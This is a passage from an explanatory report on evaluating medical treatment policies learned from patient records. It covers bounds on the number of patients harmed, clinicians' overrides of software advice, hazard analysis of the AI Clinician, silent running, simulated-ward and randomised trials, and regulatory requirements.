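Even a perfect estimate of both outcome distributions does not show how many patients a change would harm. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) gives an example in which half of all people have a good outcome under each of two treatments. Switching treatments might change nobody's outcome. But if each person's two outcomes are independent, switching makes a quarter of people worse off and a quarter better off. The outcome distributions are the same either way, so even a randomised trial with unlimited participants could not distinguish the two cases.

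What the data do provide is a range. Let $p_0(x)$ be the survival rate under current care for patients with recorded features $x$, and $p_1(x)$ the rate under the new policy. Kallus proves that the tightest possible limits on the share of patients who would survive under current care but die under the new policy are

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{p_0(x)-p_1(x),\,0\}\big]\ \le\ \text{share harmed}\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\big[\min\{p_0(x),\,1-p_1(x)\}\big]$$

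These limits apply to a choice between two treatments, or two whole courses of treatment, when the data determine both survival rates. In the earlier example, deaths fell from 210 to 180 per 1,000. If the data include no patient features, the number harmed per 1,000 could be from 0 to 180. If it is 180, all 210 patients who would have died are saved under the new policy, and 180 others die who would have lived.

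Grouping patients by recorded features narrows the range. Suppose 800 of the patients are moderately ill, with deaths falling from 80 to 56, and 200 are critical, with deaths falling from 130 to 124. At most 56 of the moderately ill patients can be harmed, because only 56 die under the new policy, and at most 70 of the critical patients can be harmed, because only 70 survive under current care. The upper limit on the number harmed falls from 180 to 126.

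The lower limit is often more useful, because it rises above zero whenever some recorded group does worse on average under the policy. In the earlier hospital example, 20% of patients were critical, and the policy raised their mortality from 50% to 52% while lowering it for everyone else. Total mortality fell, but the policy must harm at least 4 patients in every 1,000.

Finding such a group takes data because each group needs its own bound. The Hoeffding margin is $0.012\,b$ for all 10,000 patients, but $0.087\,b$ for a group of 200 of them. Even with no large weights, the bound could miss a five-percentage-point increase in the group's mortality.

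Regulators approve drugs on trial evidence that does not prove they harm no one, so it would be unreasonable to demand such proof for a treatment policy. But a lower bound on average return does not show which groups do worse, and researchers normally report a trial's serious adverse events separately from its main outcome.

### No harm among ten patients

Some harms are too rare to affect an average much but serious enough to rule out a policy. A study may report that none occurred among the patients whose treatment matched the policy. If each of $n$ independent patients suffers the harm with probability $h$, the chance of seeing no case is $(1-h)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the data at the 95% level:

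$$h_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

If none of 10 patients is seriously injured, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the injury rate is 26%. A policy that seriously injured one patient in four would have about a 6% chance of injuring none of the ten. With no injuries among 94 patients, the limit is about 3%. A study would need about 3,000 patients without a single injury to bring it down to 0.1%.

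The figure of 94 is close to the ESS in the stroke-registry study, but putting an ESS into this formula gives only a rough guide. The formula assumes that each patient has the same chance of revealing the harm, and the ESS is reliable only when the weights have little to do with the outcome. A harm that mainly follows treatments clinicians avoided violates the second condition, because it occurs in the patients with the largest weights.

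Suppose a policy would seriously harm 5% of patients, all of them in a situation that clinicians almost never allowed to arise, so that each such patient has a weight of 500. These patients make up 5%/500, or one in 10,000, of those in the records. A data set of 10,000 patients then has a 37% chance of containing none of them. When that happens, all the weights are equal and the ESS is the full 10,000. The formula would give an upper bound of 0.03% on the rate of harm, when the true rate is 5%.

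## What evidence does use on patients require beyond the estimate?

A confidence bound applies to the policy that the analyst evaluated, but a hospital that installs the software may follow a different policy. Clinicians can change or ignore the software's advice, so patients' treatment follows a *joint policy* of software and clinicians.

### The joint policy

Let $\kappa(a\mid h,a')$ be the probability that a clinician gives treatment $a$ to a patient with history $h$ after seeing a recommendation of $a'$. The joint policy is then

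$$\pi_{\text{joint}}(a\mid h)=\sum_{a'}\kappa(a\mid h,a')\,\pi_e(a'\mid h)$$

The resulting policy is the target policy if clinicians always follow the software's advice, and ordinary practice if they always ignore it. Past records contain no information about $\kappa$, because the clinicians in them never saw the advice.

The joint policy can also be better or worse than both of its parts. Suppose the software and the clinicians are both right for 50 of 100 patients, only the software is right for 20, only the clinicians are right for 20, and neither is right for 10. Each alone is right for 70 patients. Clinicians who accept only the good advice will be right for 90, while those who accept only the bad advice will be right for 50.

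*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) measured both a software tool's advice and what physicians did with it. The software finds 100 similar moments in past patients' records and recommends the fluid and vasopressor treatment with the lowest mortality among them, without using reinforcement learning. On 6,928 patients whose records had not been used to train it, the software's value, estimated by weighted importance sampling, was 2.97 points above the clinicians' (95% interval 1.22 to 4.61). For patients with abnormal results in many organ systems, the estimate was 2.98 points below the clinicians' (−6.24 to 1.38). That interval includes zero, but the drop relative to other patients was statistically significant.

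The researchers then gave complex cases to 228 US critical care physicians. Five experts had already rated every possible treatment for each case. Without advice, physicians chose a top-rated treatment in 47.1% of decisions. With a single recommendation on screen, they did so in 56.3%, although following the recommendation every time would have led to a top-rated treatment in only 31.8%. When the advice was poor, physicians often chose a treatment close to it, and those choices were top-rated far more often than choices further away. The increase from 47.1% to 56.3% was not statistically significant (p = 0.077), so the experiment does not establish that the software helped.

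The display also affected physicians' choices. Another group saw a list of treatments to avoid, generated by the same model, and chose a top-rated treatment in only 42.9% of decisions. When that list was poor, they chose a treatment on it 4.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% for unaided physicians. An off-policy estimate of the underlying recommendations would be the same for both displays.

### Effects that appear only in use

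The usual reward does not account for the time clinicians spend on advice. In a 20-bed unit, software that gives a recommendation for each patient every four hours produces 120 a day, and hourly software produces 480. The physicians in Sivaraman and colleagues' experiment took a median of 106 seconds per case. At that speed, the unit's clinicians would together spend about 3.5 hours a day on four-hourly advice and 14 hours on hourly advice, though they would be faster with patients they already know.

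Zhao points out that alert fatigue and automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine, can cause harm even when a model is accurate. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) cites an alert for acute kidney injury that performed well on past data but worsened outcomes in use. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) says more cautiously that a trial of such an alert showed possible harm in some contexts.

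Software that messages patients also depends on how they react. Zhao notes that people may get used to repeated messages or find them a burden, and that a missing reply may mean a patient has stopped taking part. Records of patients who never received such messages cannot show when patients would start to ignore them.

The software also changes the records that later evaluations will use. If clinicians accept nine in ten recommendations, few new patients will receive anything else, and overlap will shrink for every alternative, including the practice that the software replaced. A hospital that later suspects the policy is out of date will have less evidence to test that suspicion.

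### The evidence ladder

Zhao arranges the evidence for a treatment policy as a ladder with six rungs, where higher rungs depend on lower ones and do not replace them. For example, if a policy's reward was badly chosen, a well-run trial may only confirm that the policy achieves the wrong goal.

| Rung | What it can reveal that earlier rungs cannot |
|---|---|
| Formulation | Whether the recorded conditions, treatments and reward match the clinical problem |
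| Identification | Whether the records can support the comparison at all |
| Estimation | How the policy's average return compares with usual care, and how uncertain that is |
| Stress testing | Whether the result survives other rewards, hidden causes, patient groups and changes in practice |
| Prospective study | What clinicians and patients do with the advice, and whether outcomes change |
| Lifecycle monitoring | Whether the benefit lasts as patients, staff and standards of care change |

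Off-policy evaluation belongs to the third and fourth rungs. The fifth covers silent running, limited use as decision support, and then controlled trials, which Zhao would introduce as the risk permits. The more immediate and irreversible an action is, the more evidence it should require. A researcher can safely randomise a reminder message early on, but randomising a vasopressor dose needs much more preparation.

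### Counting dangerous recommendations

*Hazard analysis* looks for plainly dangerous recommendations, which an average return can hide. Experts describe situations in which a decision could seriously injure a patient, and analysts count how often the policy makes that decision.

Festor, Jia and colleagues used a safety engineering method called AMLAS to assess the AI Clinician. They defined four hazards, too little and too much of each of two drugs, and searched 984,269 decision points in MIMIC-III for them.

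| Hazardous decision | Decision points where it could occur | How often clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no fluid and no vasopressor, despite very low blood pressure | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| Highest vasopressor dose, despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid, despite low blood pressure and signs of low blood volume | 661 | 53.8% |
| Highest fluid dose, despite normal blood pressure and signs of fluid overload | 9,409 | 37.4% |

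The original AI Clinician chose the hazardous option less often than clinicians in three of the four scenarios. In the other, the third in the table, there was no significant difference. The researchers then retrained it with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision. Clinicians had made 21,489 hazardous decisions, while the original policy recommended 20,079 and the retrained policy 18,929, which is 12% fewer than the clinicians made.

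This kind of check has an advantage over a value estimate because it needs only the policy's recommendations for recorded patients, without importance weights or predicted outcomes. But those patients reached their conditions under clinicians' care, so the count does not cover hazards in the conditions that the policy's own earlier treatments would produce.

The retrained policy still made almost 19,000 hazardous recommendations because a penalty only lowers a decision's estimated value, and large enough expected rewards elsewhere can outweigh it. Zhao therefore argues that hard clinical exclusions should not be enforced only through large negative rewards. A separate filter could block these decisions entirely, but someone would have to decide on the exceptions. Some of the "hazardous" decisions may have been reasonable. Clinicians left very low blood pressure largely untreated in more than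 half of cases, often in patients who were otherwise less ill, and the data probably included some dying patients despite attempts to exclude them.

Festor, Jia and colleagues also estimated values of 99.5 for the original policy, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for clinicians. If survival and death still score +100 and −100, a value of 99.5 means that almost nobody dies. Estimates this implausible are a poor guide to how much the safety penalty reduces survival. The researchers call their hazard analysis necessary but not sufficient, and note that it omits other known dangers, such as giving fluid to patients with heart failure.

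### Silent running

In *silent running*, software processes live hospital data, but the treating clinicians never see its advice. Researchers can check whether measurements arrive in time, how often the system fails to respond, and what it would recommend for current patients. A research database does not reveal these problems because it already contains laboratory results that were still pending when the clinician had to act. Silent running provides no information about $\kappa$, however.

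The AI Clinician's developers began with what they called shadow mode, in which off-duty intensive-care clinicians reviewed batches of patient data along with the system's suggestions. Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2* describes the next study, registered as NCT05748301, which was to run the system in real time at the bedside in four intensive-care units across two London hospital groups. The 64 planned participants included both doctors and patients.

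Doctors would record whether the suggested dose seemed right, whether they would change their prescription, and whether they would intervene if a machine were about to give it automatically. The study would also log delays, breakdowns and missing data. It would admit only patients who were to receive full treatment, which should exclude those moving to comfort care. The study has no comparison group and tests feasibility in preparation for a large randomised trial.

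Syfrah (2023), a copy of the registry entry, gives a planned end date of June 2023 and a current status of "unknown". The entry dates from February 2023 and contains no results, so it does not yet show whether the AI Clinician helps patients.

### Unsafe advice on a simulated ward

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues used a simulated ward to study how doctors handle bad advice, so no real patients were at risk. They placed 38 intensive-care physicians, one at a time, in the ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, paper charts and a nurse played by a researcher. Each physician prescribed fluids and vasopressors for six simulated patients with sepsis, saw a recommendation for each, and could then revise the doses. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves, and two of the six each physician saw were deliberately unsafe.

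Physicians changed their prescriptions in 46% of cases after seeing the advice. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones if a machine were about to carry them out. If asking for a senior opinion also counts as catching the error, they caught 92% of the unsafe recommendations. When the nurse argued for the unsafe advice, two junior doctors changed their minds and accepted it.

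Suppose those rates held on a real ward and 5% of recommendations were unsafe. Of every 1,000 recommendations, 50 would be unsafe. Doctors would let about eight of those through and would also stop about 275 safe ones. An evaluation of the software alone would count all 50 unsafe recommendations but leave out the 275 safe ones that doctors rejected.

The rates in real practice could be worse, because the unsafe doses were extreme and the physicians had no time pressure and no other patients. A policy's mistakes may be harder to notice than these doses, particularly when the policy is meant to depart from usual practice. The software's explanations did not seem to help much. The 19 physicians with eye-tracking data looked more at the software's screen when the advice was unsafe, but not more at its explanations.

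### Randomising decisions and patients

A *micro-randomised trial* randomises the same person many times. For example, a phone app might randomly send a reminder on some days and not others, and researchers then compare what people do after a reminder with what they do without one. They can also measure whether the effect fades with repetition, which a trial that randomises each person once shows less directly. Zhao credits HeartSteps, a series of physical activity studies, with helping to establish the design.

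The design also produces unusually good data for off-policy evaluation. The researchers set the probability of each message, so the behaviour policy is known, hidden causes cannot influence which message is sent, and overlap holds for every message the trial may send. However, it suits only actions that are safe to randomise repeatedly.

*The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* (Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2024) reports REINFORCE, a trial of text messages about taking diabetes medication. The trial randomised patients rather than messages, assigning 29 to daily texts and 31 to no texts for six months. A reinforcement learning program chose the content of each text and kept learning from how patients responded. Electronic pill bottles recorded when patients took their medication.

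Average adherence was 74.3% with the texts and 67.7% without. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the gap was 13.6 percentage points (95% interval 1.7 to 27.1). Because the control group received no messages, the trial does not show how much of the benefit came from personalising the texts and how much from receiving any daily text. The outcome was adherence rather than blood glucose or health.

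Adherence was 90.7% on days when patients received a text about their recent record of taking medication, compared with about 76% for most other kinds of text. This feedback may work well, or the patients who received it may have been more reliable already, since the program chose texts partly on the basis of past adherence. Choosing texts at random with fixed probabilities would have separated the two explanations.

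When software advises clinicians, a trial can randomise whether they see the advice. Comparing the groups then estimates the effect of the joint policy of clinician and software, including overrides and delays, and randomisation balances hidden causes between the groups on average. Clinicians may apply what they learn from the software to patients in the control group, so some trials will need to randomise whole wards or periods of time.

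Collecting the data prospectively is not enough to achieve this. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a prospective study of TREWS, a sepsis warning system, that covered more than 590,000 patient encounters. Hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. But the clinicians decided which alerts to answer first, so the difference may reflect which patients they chose rather than the faster response. The same doubt applies to OVISS's link between following a rule and surviving.

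### Insulin dosing on real patients

RL-DITR, the insulin-dosing system that Wang and colleagues trained on a learned patient model, went through several of these stages. Three experts compared its plans with those of treating physicians and preferred RL-DITR's 64.2% of the time. In a bedside study of 20 patients, endocrinologists adopted 77.5% of its plans at a second review, a higher share than at the first. They became more willing to follow its advice with experience, so even a good measurement of $\kappa$ may not stay accurate for long.

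The researchers then ran a five-day trial in 16 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Physicians adopted 90.2% of the recommendations. Average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L between the first and last 24 hours, and time in the target range rose from 61.4% to 85.5%. No patient had severe hypoglycaemia, but with only 16 patients, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate is about 17%.

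The trial had no control group, and patients admitted for poor glucose control would probably also have improved with a physician adjusting their insulin. The result shows that the system can run on a ward under close supervision, but not that it doses insulin better than doctors do.

A larger trial provides the missing kind of comparison, but for a different system. In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, researchers randomised 149 adults with type 2 diabetes to AI-supported dosing or dosing by senior physicians. According to *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of such trials, patients spent 76.4% of the time in the target range with the software and 73.6% with the physicians. The difference was 2.7 percentage points (interval −2.7 to 8.0), which met the trial's standard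 for being no worse than senior physicians. The review describes the system as machine learning-driven, a broader category than reinforcement learning.

### Has a trial ever checked an offline estimate?

None of these studies compares a policy's earlier offline estimate with the results of a controlled trial of the same policy. RL-DITR comes closest, because its developers reported a favourable estimate by weighted importance sampling before the trial. But the estimate compared the policy with other methods, while the trial compared patients' results with their own from four days earlier. REINFORCE had a control group, but its program kept learning during the trial, so there was no fixed policy to evaluate in advance.

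Sivaraman and colleagues offer a weaker check. Their offline estimates suggested that the advice was worse than clinicians' decisions in some kinds of complex case, and expert ratings of six complex cases suggested the same. This agreement is encouraging, but neither method measured what happened to patients who received the advice.

A proper comparison between the estimate and a trial's results would require the trial to record the reward used in the estimate, enrol similar patients and report how often clinicians followed the advice. Otherwise, a disappointing trial could mean that the estimate was wrong, the patients were different or clinicians rarely followed the advice. Without such comparisons, researchers cannot say from clinical experience how large the errors in these estimates usually are.

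### What regulators and reporting guidelines ask for

Legal requirements depend on what the software is for. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues note that regulators want a clear statement of intended purpose and that even advisory tools face rigorous testing and audits. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires a clinical evaluation and defines clinical data as information from the use of a device. An estimate of how patients would have fared under advice that nobody followed fits that definition poorly. However, the regulation lets manufacturers argue for non-clinical evidence in some cases. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to override it and be aware of automation bias.

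In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Hospitals can use exempt software without the Food and Drug Administration reviewing any evidence of benefit. The agency has proposed a framework for the software it does regulate that covers a product's whole life, and Festor, Jia and colleagues see this framework as a natural place for hazard analysis. Neither the law nor the proposed framework makes an off-policy estimate sufficient proof that a treatment policy is safe.

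DECIDE-AI is a 2022 guideline for reporting early clinical studies of AI decision support. Researchers who follow it describe the users, how the system fitted into the users' work, how often users agreed with it, and any errors or harms. Records made before anyone used the system cannot contain this information. The guideline does not set a standard for how good the results must be.

*The Helicobacter pylori AI-clinician harnesses artificial intelligence to personalise H. pylori treatment* describes a policy trained on past treatments for a stomach infection, and warns that its own system is uncertified and should not yet guide the care of new patients. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* accepts decision support in sepsis at this stage, but calls for stronger evidence before software acts without supervision.

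### The case against waiting for trials

Requiring a trial for everything would take many patients and a long time. A trial needs about 5,500 patients to detect a fall in mortality from 21% to 18% with the usual 80% power, and about 51,000 to detect a fall to 20%. Testing 50 candidate policies against one shared control group would take about 140,000 patients even for the larger effect, before any correction for multiple testing. By the time the results arrived, the developers might have retrained the software and the guidelines might have changed.

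Delay can also harm patients if the policy is better than current care. A trial result is limited too, because it is an average over the patients enrolled, under one version of the software, with clinicians who knew that researchers were watching.

These are good reasons to choose trials carefully and to accept weaker evidence for low-risk, reversible actions, but they do not make the offline estimate more accurate. Policies that change vasopressor doses are hard to test in trials, which is a reason to bring very few candidates to trial, and off-policy evaluation can help select them.

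### Screening policies before a trial

Zhao describes retrospective performance as an early result rather than a failed clinical trial. Offline studies can rule out policies with too little support in the records and compare different formulations before any patient is exposed to them. Errors matter less in screening than in approval, because wrongly rejecting a good policy denies patients a possible benefit but doesn't expose them to a dangerous treatment. Confounding can still cause the same useful treatment to be rejected repeatedly, so researchers should record why they dropped each candidate.

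*Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision-support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (Alves, Laurentino and colleagues, 2026) uses off-policy evaluation in this limited role outside medicine. It takes data from a finished randomised experiment and estimates which adaptive policies, if any, would have done better than the experiment's fixed allocation. In the paper's simulations, adaptive policies helped when people responded differently to the options and offered little otherwise, so the estimate can also show that an adaptive experiment is not worth running. The paper treats the results as a way to screen candidate policies, not as a guarantee of how they will rank in use, partly because the estimate assumes a fixed rule, whereas an adaptive policy changes as data come in.

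Knowing why an estimate fails can also help researchers decide what to test. Parbhoo, Joshi and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Generalizing Off-Policy Evaluation From a Causal Perspective For Sequential Decision-Making*, recommend stating the evaluation's exact causal question, then checking whether the records can answer it. If they cannot, the missing information shows where an experiment or expert knowledge is needed. Suppose two sepsis policies differ only in when they start vasopressors, and comparing them requires information about patients that was not recorded. A trial of that one decision would be more useful than a trial of two complete policies with 25 treatments each.

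Estimates within patient groups can help set a trial's limits. Sivaraman and colleagues' results would justify starting with simpler cases, or flagging complex ones and displaying the advice differently. Zhao similarly suggests using uncertainty, so that the software withholds advice or refers the patient to a clinician when there is little evidence. Past records also supply the mortality rates and patient numbers needed to plan the trial's size.

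### Asking clinicians about treatments not given

In *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*, Tang and Wiens (2023) propose a step between evaluating a policy on past records and testing it in a trial. Clinicians judge how a past patient would have fared under a different treatment. The analyst then combines these *counterfactual annotations* with the recorded outcomes.

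Adding the annotations as extra patients can bias the estimate. Suppose 100 patients are less ill and 100 are severely ill, and half of each group received a drug. Among those treated, 45 of the 50 less ill patients and 25 of the 50 severely ill patients survived, so the expected survival rate if everyone received the drug is 70%. Clinicians now annotate the 50 severely ill patients who did not receive the drug, and correctly judge that 25 would have survived with it. Pooling these 50 annotations with the 100 treated patients' outcomes gives 95/150, or 63%, because severely ill patients now make up two-thirds of the data instead of half.

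Tang and Wiens avoid this by dividing each patient's weight between the recorded outcome and any annotations, so that annotation does not change how much a patient counts. In the example, each severely ill patient counts once and each treated patient who was less ill counts twice, which gives (90 + 50)/200, or 70%. In their tests on simple decision problems and a healthcare simulator, the method was more accurate than importance sampling alone and was robust to some errors in the annotations.

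If the clinicians are too optimistic and judge that 35 of the 50 would have survived, the estimate rises to 75%, and more annotations with the same bias would not correct it. For treatments that clinicians have never given to such patients, where the method is most tempting, the estimate depends entirely on their judgement. For a long hospital stay, the clinicians would also have to imagine every later decision. In Sivaraman and colleagues' experiment, unaided physicians chose an average of 7.7 different treatments for the same complex case. An analyst would therefore need several annotators per patient and should report how much they disagree.
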